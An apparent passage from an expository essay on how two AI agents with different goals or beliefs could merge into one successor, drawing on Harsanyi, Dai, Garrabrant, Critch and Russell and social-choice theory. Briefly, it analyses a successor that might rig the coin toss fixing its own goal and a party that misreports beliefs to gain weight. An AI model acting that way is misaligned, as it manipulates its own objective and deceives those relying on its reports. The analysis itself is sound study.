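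Developers who want a language model to be both helpful and harmless face a version of the choice between a mixture and a fixed compromise. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) trained one expert model for each objective and used small networks to blend the experts at every layer. They evolved a population of these networks, keeping the ones that added most to the region of trade-offs covered, instead of training them on a weighted sum of the objectives. A user's preferences then determine which network is used. The method scored best among comparable methods on all three tasks and covered more of the dents in the frontier.

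A developer who cares only about average scores could choose at random between the models at the two ends of a dent and do at least as well as with any blend inside it. A user with one important question might reasonably prefer the blend, since the random choice could produce a reckless or useless answer. Two merging AIs are in the developer's position if their utilities already reflect everything they care about, including how much they dislike a bad draw.

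## Does the need for a coin flip mean the successor should not maximize expected utility?

The paperclip and staple AIs would both agree to merge if a fair coin toss chose the successor's goal, but one of them would refuse if either goal were certain. An expected-utility agent can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, and an average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers.

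Under the independence axiom, mixing the same chance of a third option into two options doesn't change how an agent ranks them. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A, which gives the parties utilities of (1, 0), and B, which gives them (0, 1). Mixing a 50 percent chance of A into each leaves A unchanged and turns B into a fair coin toss between A and B. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between these too, so an agent that strictly prefers the toss violates it. Such an agent can still satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity.

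An agent that is merely indifferent between A and B can toss a coin and still maximize expected utility, but the parties can't rely on it to toss the coin, because a slight improvement in either option would make it prefer that option.

Dai concluded in 2008 that two rational AIs might be unable to agree to merge into a rational AI, yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one. He inferred that we shouldn't expect standard decision theory to constrain AIs, and that we need a broader definition of rationality. In his view, the theory was meant for individuals, while an AI may have to represent a group because it came from a merger or because its designers built it to benefit many people.

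### Who can refuse?

In the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Dai returned to the problem and suggested adding a requirement to Mennen's axioms that the AI shouldn't make anyone worse off in expected utility than they would be without the AI. If two agents would otherwise fight over the universe and either could win, this requirement rules out giving everything to one of them for certain. It allows an even lottery, which an expected-utility AI can't strictly prefer. Dai wrote that expected-utility rationality doesn't seem to be "closed under bargaining".

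Other commenters objected to the requirement. One said it would protect a kidnapper who enjoys keeping a slave, since freeing the slave makes the kidnapper worse off. Another was willing to let some agents lose out if they insist on destructive fights or have all-or-nothing goals that prevent compromise. Dai replied that the builders of an AI don't decide alone who may lose, because anyone with the power to stop the project has to expect to do at least as well under it as by stopping it.

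Another suggestion was that people would accept an AI that harms some of them if nobody could tell in advance who the losers would be. Dai agreed, but pointed out that the losers must be unable to identify themselves even if they know every detail of the AI's design. Otherwise, each person's best plan is to study the design and try to stop the project if the result looks bad for them. A coin flip meets this condition more easily than a complicated calculation does, because studying the design doesn't reveal how the coin will land.

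### Tossing the coin first

The main reply to Dai was that the parties can toss the coin before they build the successor. One participant in the thread recalled proposing this in a January 2011 email. Once the agents agree on a point on the frontier, they can agree on a procedure, with coin tosses if necessary, that always produces an ordinary expected-utility agent and gives each of them the agreed expected utility. Slepnev's random draw of weights is one such procedure.

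The parties lose nothing if the successor maximizes expected utility. Slepnev's method already reaches every efficient point, so a successor designed to prefer coin flips can't serve both of them better.

Dai accepted that the procedure works but found it unsatisfying, because the original agents choose the lottery themselves and the resulting AI doesn't embody their joint preferences. He argued that if you can carry out your preferences only by flipping a coin to choose an expected-utility AI, then your preferences aren't those of an expected-utility agent. The other participant asked what it means for two agents to have joint preferences at all.

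The paperclip and staple AIs each have preferences that obey every axiom. There are deals that both would accept, but the two AIs have no shared ranking of those deals. To get one they need a rule, and some reasonable rules, like Nash's, violate independence. So Dai is right about how the parties choose a successor. But it doesn't follow that the successor should choose the same way, just as founders who draw lots to decide who will run their company needn't want that person to make decisions by drawing lots.

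Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a variant in which the successor's utility function depends on the coin. For instance, the successor could maximize 10*u*₁ + *u*₂ if the coin lands heads and *u*₁ + 10*u*₂ if it lands tails. Suppose it can be sure of reaching either target. If it makes paperclips after heads and staples after tails, it scores 10 either way. If it makes paperclips regardless, it scores 10 after heads and 1 after tails, or 5.5 on average. It strictly prefers to follow the coin but still obeys all four axioms, because the coin's result is now part of each outcome.

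Dai thought this might be "too much of a hack" and asked for a general procedure that would lead to it. It also has two more specific problems. One is that it violates Pareto indifference. The predecessors don't care which side of the coin stands for paperclips, so they are indifferent between following the coin and doing the reverse, but the successor's utility is 10 for following it and 1 for the reverse. The violation is mostly harmless as long as the coin has no connection with anything else.

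The more serious problem is that the successor may want to rig the coin. If its chance of success is 0.9 with paperclips and 0.8 with staples, it expects to score 9 after heads and 8 after tails, so it would prefer heads. The parties have to keep the coin out of the successor's reach or toss it before they switch the successor on. If they toss it beforehand, they might as well use the simpler procedure.

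### The same dispute in economics

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk name Diamond (1967) and Epstein and Segal (1992) as critics of Harsanyi's theorem who reject independence. Diamond's example has the same structure as A and B. Society is indifferent about which of two people gets a benefit, but he thought it should prefer a fair coin toss to giving the benefit to the first person, because the toss gives the second person a chance. He accepted independence for individuals, who can reasonably care only about how things turn out, but rejected it for society because society also cares about how it makes its choices.

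The toss between A and B is fair ex ante, since both parties expect 0.5 before the coin lands. It is as unfair as possible ex post, when one party has everything and the other has nothing. Option C, which gives each party 0.4, is equal at both times. Diamond's objection is about fairness ex ante and is compatible with the Pareto condition. A person who chooses C over the toss for the sake of equal results has to reject that condition, because both parties expect less from C.

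Harsanyi replied in *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions* (1975) that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality". If anything, he thought, people should meet a higher standard of rationality when deciding on behalf of others than in their private affairs. He also doubted that lotteries make a decision fairer. Even if they do, he argued, there has already been one, because chance determines who is born into which position.

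The philosopher John Broome defended independence by describing the outcomes more fully. Suppose a mother has one treat and two children. A child who loses a fair toss and a child she passes over both go without the treat, but only the second can complain of unfairness. If the mother assigns a utility of 1 to giving the treat to the winner of a toss and 0.8 to giving it to a child of her choice, she prefers the toss without violating any axiom.

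*Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post from December 2012, applies the same defence to a parent who has one old car to give away. It asks whether the parent would be just as happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which child behaved better as to toss a coin, if the teacher seemed equally likely to name either child. A parent who cared only about the probabilities would have to say yes. Most parents would presumably say no because they also care about how the decision is made, so the description of the outcome should include this. A commenter thought that the parent tosses the coin to prove that they have no favourite. Someone choosing between two equally nice shells on a beach has no reason to toss a coin.

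The danger with this defence is that we could explain away any violation of independence by adding detail to the outcomes. The post allows agents to care about anything, but points out that there are many things they don't in fact care about.

This defence is of limited use for merging AIs. The paperclip AI cares only about the number of paperclips, so losing a fair toss is no better for it than losing without one. It wants the toss only for the chance of winning. A successor that assigned a value of 0.2 to fair procedures would have an aim that neither predecessor has.

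Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal agreed with Diamond and replaced independence with weaker conditions. They kept the Pareto condition but let social welfare be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, curved so that it favours equal chances. A simple example is the product of the two expected utilities, which is 0 for A, 0 for B, 0.16 for C and 0.25 for the toss. One of their weaker conditions is that someone indifferent between A and B should also be indifferent between a lottery with a 30 percent chance of A and a 70 percent chance of B and a lottery with those chances swapped. The product meets this condition here because it is 0.21 for both lotteries.

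### A couple that violates independence

Scott Garrabrant argued for giving up independence in a series of posts on "geometric rationality", which *Unpacking geometric rationality* (2025) tries to restate more simply. A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1 and its own weight. It calculates a lottery's expected utility under each function and takes the weighted geometric mean of the results. With two equally weighted functions, this mean is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, so the agent ranks lotteries by that product. An expected-utility agent is the special case with one function.

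Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as one agent. Alice would like to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. Garrabrant gave no utilities, but we can choose some that fit his story:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
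|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

If California is not a possibility, the couple prefers Boston. With an 80 percent chance of California, Bob expects to gain so much from California that they plan to go to Atlanta if that offer doesn't come. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, so they violate the independence axiom.

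The usual objection is that someone could exploit them by waiting until they have chosen the plan with Atlanta and the job offer has failed to arrive, then charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replied that they wouldn't pay. They still take into account the possibility that Bob got what he wanted, even though they now know he didn't, and they keep to the plan that was fair from the start. Decision theorists call this being updateless.

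One commenter objected that Bob could instead promise to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, which might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant said he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for efficient compensation. Another commenter proposed giving the couple a single utility function that depends on whether the job offer arrives. This is Yudkowsky's design, with the offer in place of the coin.

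An ordinary expected-utility successor can carry out the couple's plan even more simply, by adding their utilities with equal weights. California then scores 1.6, Atlanta 1.1 and Boston 1, so the successor goes to California if it can and to Atlanta otherwise, which is exactly what the couple wants. It differs from them only in that it would also choose Atlanta if California had never been possible, which isn't their situation. This is another case of Stiennon's point in the comments on *A fungibility theorem* that one set of weights fits an efficient plan made in advance. The couple's violation of independence shows up only when we compare plans they would make under different priors.

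*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (2024) uses Garrabrant's idea to suggest that an economy may be a powerful, fairly stable optimizer that violates independence. Someone who cares a lot about a possible event may spend money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, they have less money and therefore less influence, so the possibility of the event changes what the economy pursues even when it doesn't occur. The post calls this only a "maybe-example". The example also involves people who keep trading with their own money, which is the arrangement a merger is supposed to replace.

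### When the loser asks for another toss

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described what might happen after the mother with one treat tosses her coin. Her daughter wins, but her son reminds her that she prefers a toss to simply giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. The mother answers that he has had his chance. Machina thought she was being consistent, because a risk someone has already taken can still matter after it is over.

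An agent that values tosses but looks only at the present can't give her answer. Suppose it ranks options by the product of the parties' expected utilities, and the coin has just landed in favour of paperclips. Making paperclips now gives the parties utilities of 1 and 0, so the product is 0. Another toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. The agent therefore tosses again, and has the same reason to do so after every toss. If each toss uses up 1 percent of the resources and the agent always assumes that the next toss will be the last, it will keep tossing until almost nothing is left.

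Garrabrant's agent avoids this by continuing to judge plans as it would have before the toss. Judged that way, one toss gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, and a second toss gives them no more than that, minus the utility lost by tossing again. So the agent sticks with the first result.

A successor that is built after the toss and maximizes expected utility needs no such loyalty to an earlier point of view. If the draw gave it weights of 10 to 1 in favour of paperclips and it is sure to reach either target, making paperclips has an expected utility of 10 and another toss has 5.5, so it refuses the second toss simply by maximizing its current utility function. The predecessors face the difficult commitment of handing over their resources before they know who has won.

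| Proposal | Why there is no second toss | What the parties have to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Toss first, then build | The successor wants the winner's goal | Both AIs give up their resources before the toss |
| Utility function that depends on the coin | The function refers to one particular toss | The successor can't influence that toss or replace the function |
| Fairness as part of the outcome | Taking the prize from the winner would also be unfair | A reliable record of the toss, and an agreed value for fairness |
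| Geometric rationality | The successor judges plans from before the toss | An agreed starting point, which the successor never abandons |

Choosing the starting point in the last row may be difficult. Suppose the successor learns that paperclips are slightly easier to make than staples. It could toss a coin to give staples a chance. Or it could go back to an earlier point, when nobody knew which would be easier, and treat that fact as a coin toss that staples have already lost. Harsanyi's remark about the lottery of birth applies the same argument to the earliest possible point. An updateless successor therefore needs a rule for how far back to look, and the predecessors would have to bargain over that rule, since it can decide which of them gets the universe.

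## What happens when the merging systems hold different beliefs?

So far the predecessors have had a common prior and have disagreed only about what they want. The case for fixed weights depends on that common prior. Dai's message about the paperclip and staple AIs has a second example, in which two AIs refuse to merge because they disagree about a fact.

The AIs find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day, at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best other use of the dollar at 2. They have different priors, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each will try its own combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, which is better than 2.

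Now suppose they merge first, and the successor's prior is the average of theirs. The successor gives each guess a probability of 0.45, so it expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils from a try and tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge.

A different way of averaging wouldn't help. If the AI that gives something up for a try is the only one that benefits from it, a try is worth making only when the combination has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Two different combinations can't both be that likely, so no successor with a single set of probabilities will make both tries, whatever weights it gives the two AIs.

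### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell found a similar problem in a case where neither party cares about the disputed fact. Alice and Bob have a robot that can give a whole cake to one of them or split it in half between them. Each of them gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. They haven't seen the cake yet. Alice thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being red and a 10 percent chance of being green, and Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

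An even split gives each of them 20. The robot could instead give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob would each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet on the cake's colour to the even split.

The bet is attractive only because they disagree. If both thought the colours equally likely, it would be a coin toss for the whole cake, and each would expect 15 from it. Both prefer the bet to the even split only if each is more than two-thirds sure of winning.

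Suppose the robot instead looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights that don't depend on the colour. What it does depends on Alice's share of the total weight:

| Alice's share of the weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits the cake or gives Bob everything | 20 or less | 20 or more |
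| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits the cake or gives Alice everything | 20 or more | 20 or less |
| More than 2/3 | Gives Alice everything | 30 | 0 |

In every row, at least one of them expects 20 or less, so no fixed weights can give them both 27. This holds even in the two tied rows, where the robot could use the colour to choose between its two best options.

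Critch and Russell compare the robot to someone who holds the money for a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors may have no other use for the answer, but the person holding the money needs it to know whom to pay.

### Weights that move with the evidence

Critch and Russell proved that an efficient successor must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the successor has since observed. Critch (2017) proved an earlier version in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

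The derivation starts from the graph of expected utilities. Each policy is still a single point, but we now calculate the first party's expected utility from the first party's beliefs and the second's from the second's. The Polytope Lemma holds here too, so an efficient policy maximizes

*w*₁E₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*u*₂]

for some nonnegative weights, where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under the two parties' beliefs.

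Suppose a single agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. In one, the first party is right about how everything works, and the agent's utility function is *u*₁. In the other, the second party is right, and the utility function is *u*₂. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, we can use them as the agent's prior probabilities for the two worlds. The agent's expected utility from a policy is then the sum above, so any policy that is best for this agent also maximizes that sum.

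This helps because we know how such an agent should respond to evidence. By Bayes's rule, after an observation *o* the probability of the first world is proportional to *w*₁P₁(*o*), where P₁(*o*) is the probability that the first party gave to *o*. The agent therefore chooses the action that maximizes

*w*₁P₁(*o*)E₁[*u*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*)E₂[*u*₂ | *o*],

which is the rule that Critch and Russell proved. If there have been many observations, P₁(*o*) is the probability of the whole sequence, given the actions that the successor took.

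In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. After the robot sees a red cake, Alice's utility has a weight of 0.9 and Bob's has a weight of 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it evenly scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 percent sure, the three scores would be 18, 20 and 12, and the robot would split the cake. A second, independent clue of the same strength in Alice's favour would change the weights to 0.36 and 0.16. Alice would then get the whole cake, because her weight would be more than twice Bob's.

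In the safe example, the successor has to decide before it observes anything, so the weights don't change. Only the other half of the rule applies, so the successor judges each AI's guess by that AI's own beliefs. It expects 2.7 utils from each try and makes both.

If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are always equal. The common factor doesn't affect the choice of action, so the weights never change. In this special case, Critch and Russell recover the fixed weighted sum, which they call Harsanyi's formula.

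A successor with an averaged prior would also treat its predecessors' beliefs as two hypotheses and trust Alice's more after a red cake, but it would keep giving her utility the same weight. Critch and Russell's successor gives more weight to the utility function of whichever party predicts better, although being right about cakes doesn't make Alice's wishes more important. The parties accept this because each expects its own predictions to be better.

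In Critch's second reading of the mathematics, the successor behaves as if it were gradually learning which utility function is correct, although the variable it learns about is a fiction we introduced for the proof. Critch suggested that a person implicitly acting on a mixture of outlooks might experience the same process as "finding an answer" to a moral question.

### A robot that changes its destination

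*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a small simulation. The simulation adapts FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second party wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20 percent chance of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

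In one run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves, and it turned down towards goal 1. Eight successes have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, under the second party's model and 100 percent under the first party's. So the second party's weight relative to the first party's had fallen to about a sixth of its original value.

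In the other run the ice was slippery, and the first move went wrong. The first party had said this couldn't happen, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing party would expect to do as the agent moved. At each step, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey under that party's beliefs. In the first run, the second party expected to do well until frame 9, when its expectations fell sharply. In the second run, the first party stopped expecting to do well after the first slip. Desai and colleagues point out that a loser in either position might be tempted to stop cooperating. In a full merger, it would no longer have any cooperation to withdraw.

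The experiment has only two runs in one tiny world, so it mainly confirms that a program can implement the theorem. But it also shows how severe the results can be, since the first party permanently lost all its influence because of one mistake. An AI that enters such a deal should therefore avoid assigning zero probability to anything that could conceivably happen.

Even a more careful party can lose a lot quickly. Take the two AIs that divide one unit of resources and value a share at its square root. If they began with equal weights and disagreed about the ice in this way, eight successful moves would reduce the second AI's share from 50 percent to about 3 percent. It could still think the bet was a good one, because by its own model it had been unlucky.

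An agent can also gain under this rule by lying about its beliefs. Suppose the robot with the cake gives Alice and Bob equal weights and Bob reports his beliefs honestly. If Alice pretends to be only 54 percent sure that the cake is red, she still gets all of it when it is red, because 0.54 is more than twice Bob's 0.1. When it is green, the weights are 0.46 and 0.9, and the robot splits the cake because 0.9 is less than twice 0.46. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, which is worse than an even split. Critch listed honest reporting among the problems that the theorem leaves unsolved, so merging AIs would need some way to check each other's beliefs as well as the successor's design.

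### Why no ordinary successor will do

In Harsanyi's framework, the merged AI has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and it values an outcome the same way whatever else turns out to be true. Economists have proved that when the original systems hold different beliefs, such an AI generally can't respect all the preferences they share.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered procedures that combine the members' beliefs into a group belief and, separately, their values into group values. They showed that if the belief procedure respects unanimity and the whole procedure guarantees Pareto-efficient decisions, then the belief procedure must be dictatorial.

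In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993) studied a single group with given preferences, as Harsanyi had. He used the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which an agent's preferences reveal both its probabilities and its utilities. If the parties' beliefs or utilities are varied enough, Pareto indifference leads to a form of dictatorship, where the successor adopts one party's probabilities or one party's utility function. Under strong Pareto and a minimal-agreement condition, no successor is possible unless the parties have identical utilities or identical beliefs. Other solutions may exist when one party's beliefs or utilities are a combination of the others'.

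Suppose Alice wants a concert ticket that Bob doesn't care about. One offer gives her the ticket if the cake is red. The other gives it to her with a 90 percent chance, decided by a random device that they both trust. Alice is indifferent between these offers because she thinks the cake is 90 percent likely to be red, and Bob is indifferent too. By Pareto indifference, the successor must also be indifferent. If it gives Alice's utility any weight, it must therefore assign a 90 percent probability to a red cake.

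The same argument, applied to a prize that only Bob wants, requires the successor's probability for a red cake to be 10 percent. The successor can't have two probabilities for the same event, so it has to ignore either Alice or Bob. The argument still works if Alice's probability is 51 percent and Bob's is 50.

Critch and Russell's successor avoids this by giving nine times as much weight to Alice's ticket when the cake is red as when it is green. This makes the two offers equally good without fixing the successor's probability for red at 90 percent. Yudkowsky's suggestion of a utility function that depends on a coin has the same form. So the parties can have an expected-utility successor that respects everything they agree on if they let its values depend on facts that neither of them cares about.

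### Agreement for opposite reasons

Many economists blame the Pareto condition instead. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group of citizens expects the bridge to sweep away the old way of life and welcomes that. The rest are glad because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave the old way of life alone. Everybody wants the bridge, but the two groups have opposite hopes and opposite expectations. Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued that it gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge.

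Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, gave a more violent example. Two gentlemen can fight a duel at dawn or call it off. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, he expects

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

from the duel, so both prefer to fight. They would call it off if they had similar beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues didn't claim that this shows the duel should be stopped, only that society can't justify it by pointing out that both men want it.

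Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, applied Pareto indifference only to options whose probabilities everybody agrees on. Under this condition, the merged AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the original systems' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. The weights need not be positive, and the weights on utilities can differ from the weights on probabilities. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, used stronger axioms to settle the weights. His rule combines relative utilitarianism with an equal average of everyone's beliefs.

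Averaging beliefs and utilities can reverse a preference that nobody opposed. In one of Brandl's examples, Ann gives one state of the world a probability of 90 percent and Bill gives it 10 percent. An uncertain option leads to outcome *a* in that state and *b* otherwise, and a safe option always leads to *c*. Ann assigns *a*, *b* and *c* utilities of 1, 0 and 0.9, while Bill assigns them 0, 1 and 0.8. Both options are worth 0.9 to Ann, so she is indifferent, while Bill prefers the uncertain one, by 0.9 to 0.8. But after averaging, the uncertain option is worth 0.5 and the safe one 0.85. Brandl thought that the safe option should win, because Ann and Bill like the uncertain one for opposite reasons.

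In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) distinguished trade based on different tastes, which can't be wrong, from trade based on incompatible beliefs, where at least one side may well be mistaken. They proposed that one option dominates another only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could make it attractive to all of them. The bet on the cake fails this test because no probability of red gives both Alice and Bob more than a two-thirds chance of winning. The two tries at the safe fail for the same reason.

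So the restricted condition allows the successor that Dai's AIs refused to build, and their reason for refusing it was a spurious agreement. They weren't necessarily wrong to refuse. Mongin and Gilboa were writing about an observer who decides for a society and can overrule its members, but nobody overrules two AIs that are considering a merger. If each expects 2.7 utils from staying separate and only 2 from merging, they will stay separate, even though an observer can see that at least one of their dollars will be wasted. The AIs can see this too, because they know that their guesses differ, but each thinks that the other will waste its dollar.

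### What weaker conditions preserve

Recent papers try to keep as much of Harsanyi's conclusion as possible without respecting spurious agreement. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2024), Pivato and Tchouante argue that the restricted condition of 2004 is still too strong. People may agree on a probability only because each lacks a different piece of information, and they would all change their minds if they pooled what they knew. They also object that one theorem shouldn't settle both what a group ought to believe, which is a question about evidence, and whose interests count for how much, which is an ethical question.

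Their own Pareto condition relies on events whose probabilities almost everyone agrees on, whatever else they believe. Two AIs might have very different forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, but both would give each possible value of its tenth decimal digit a chance of about 10 percent. Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people agree about roulette wheels. If the successor respects shared preferences among gambles on events like these, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the original AIs' utility functions, but the condition places no limits on its beliefs. Merging AIs could then bargain over the weights and separately look for the best forecasting method.

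A separate condition deals with beliefs and covers only choices between gambles with the same two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. If all the parties maximize expected utility, this condition makes the successor's probabilities a weighted average of theirs.

According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), if the successor satisfies only approximate versions of the Pareto conditions, its utility function is still approximately a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, and its probabilities are still approximately a weighted combination of theirs.

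Another approach keeps the full Pareto condition but lets agents be unsure of the probabilities. Alice might find any probability of red between 40 and 90 percent plausible, and Bob any between 10 and 60 percent. Each ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good under every probability they find plausible, so they leave many pairs of options unranked. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a 2016 result by Danan and others for agents of this kind. The successor can give all of them positive weight as long as at least one set of probabilities is plausible to everyone. Here it could use any range between 40 and 60 percent. However, the successor also has no preference between some options, so it needs another rule for choosing between them.

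That escape is fragile. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2026) allows agents to find some probabilities more plausible than others. The successor then has to ignore somebody unless there is a set of probabilities that all the agents consider *most* plausible. If Alice's single most plausible figure is 55 percent and Bob's is 50, the successor has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure nearly as plausible.

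Kurata and Nakamura found that merging can cause problems even when the parties have exactly the same range of beliefs. They added a condition that the successor must respect shared doubts, meaning that if no predecessor considers one option at least as good as another, the successor can't either. In their example, a reform gives one politician a utility of 30 and the other −70, and future events determine which of them gains. Both consider any probability from 20 to 80 percent plausible for either result, and the status quo gives both of them 0. Neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, because each can imagine being the likely winner. Yet the two utilities from the reform always add up to −40, so a successor with equal weights would prefer the status quo, which breaks the condition. They proved that, apart from special cases where beliefs are precise, a successor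 that meets the condition must serve only one party's goals. The problem disappears if the successor has to respect shared doubts only when the parties agree on which outcomes are better. Its set of plausible beliefs must then include some mixture of every combination of the parties' beliefs, so it can't simply discard one party's views.

### Would AIs that share their evidence still disagree?

All of this matters much less if advanced AIs end up with nearly the same beliefs. Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. They call any disagreement that remains a persistent disagreement. Many ordinary disagreements would be resolved by that process.

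In an example from Mongin, two people can agree on an answer that their combined information would show to be wrong. Each draws a ball from an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones, looks at it in private and puts it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn was more likely odd or even. Someone who drew a black ball thinks that probably no white balls were drawn, so they answer "even". Someone who drew a white ball thinks it was probably the only one, so they answer "odd". If both drew white balls, both answer "odd", although the number drawn was two.

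If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two and they are both wrong. The observer can work this out from their answers, and so can they if they hear each other's. A successor that averaged their original beliefs would have kept a mistake that one exchange of messages would correct.

The same reasoning applies to bets. If Alice learns that Bob is willing to bet the whole cake that it is green, she should wonder whether he has seen it. Critch noted that the theorem rewards whoever predicts best, which isn't appropriate while one party still has evidence that the other lacks. Alice might prefer to give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's information. Critch suggested that each party could state its beliefs as a function of the other's, and they could then look for a stable pair of beliefs. There may be several such pairs, and Critch left open how to choose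 among them.

Two AIs that began with the same prior and shared all their evidence would have the same beliefs, because both would apply Bayes's rule to the same inputs. In the case of the safe, Dai assumed that the AIs had different priors, and sharing evidence can't remove that difference. It isn't clear how much the priors of real systems would differ. AIs that learned from much of the same data might agree on almost everything the data covers. An AI that found out its prior was an accident of how it was trained might also trust it less. But neither of these guarantees that two AIs would agree about an alien safe.

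Small differences in belief are enough for the impossibility theorems to apply, but the parties lose little from them. Suppose the two AIs with square-root utilities from the earlier example disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is equally sure of its own prediction, and the successor will learn the answer before it divides the resources. The table gives the utility that each AI expects by its own beliefs.

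| How sure each AI is | Weights stay equal | Weights move with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.7071 | 0.7072 |
| 60% | 0.7071 | 0.7211 |
| 90% | 0.7071 | 0.9055 |

At 51 percent, the systems gain almost nothing from the bet and could reasonably choose a simpler successor with fixed weights. But at 90 percent, choosing that successor would mean giving up more than a fifth of what they could expect.

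Small disagreements can still add up if they recur. Suppose one AI gives a certain kind of event a 51 percent chance each time, the other gives it 49 percent, and the first is right. If neither ever changes its estimate, the weights will typically have shifted to around 3,000 to 1 in the first AI's favor after 10,000 independent cases. Few competent forecasters would ignore that much evidence, and two AIs that learned from the results would agree long before then.

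Lasting disagreements are more likely where evidence is scarce, such as those about regions too distant to observe. The successor then sees nothing that could change the weights. To be efficient, it still has to judge each predecessor's goals by that predecessor's own beliefs, so it may spend resources on two plans that cannot both succeed.

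## Do real AI systems have the preferences the theorem requires?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each predecessor is an expected-utility agent whose preferences are complete and fixed. Dai proposed in 2008 that AIs average their utility functions, but later conceded that they may well not have explicit ones. In that case, he wrote, the proposal isn't much better than saying that humans could merge their utility functions.

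Dai saw two ways the argument could still hold. First, an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit record of its values, because such a record protects it from drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. Second, AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and build successors with compromise values. The closest human equivalent is perhaps having and raising children together, but Dai expected the AI version to take much less effort and fewer resources. He thought AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximizers, would have an advantage in both respects, which he considered bad news.

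The second rescue gives up the theorem. A weighted sum needs utilities to add, so it matters whether real systems have anything like them.

### Utilities fitted to choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models already choose as if they had utility functions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, which had to reply "A" or "B" to indicate the event they preferred. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to estimate how often a model chose one event over the other.

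They then gave each event *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and looked for the numbers that best fitted the formula

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If both variances are 0.5 and the averages are one unit apart, the model should choose the better event about 84 percent of the time.

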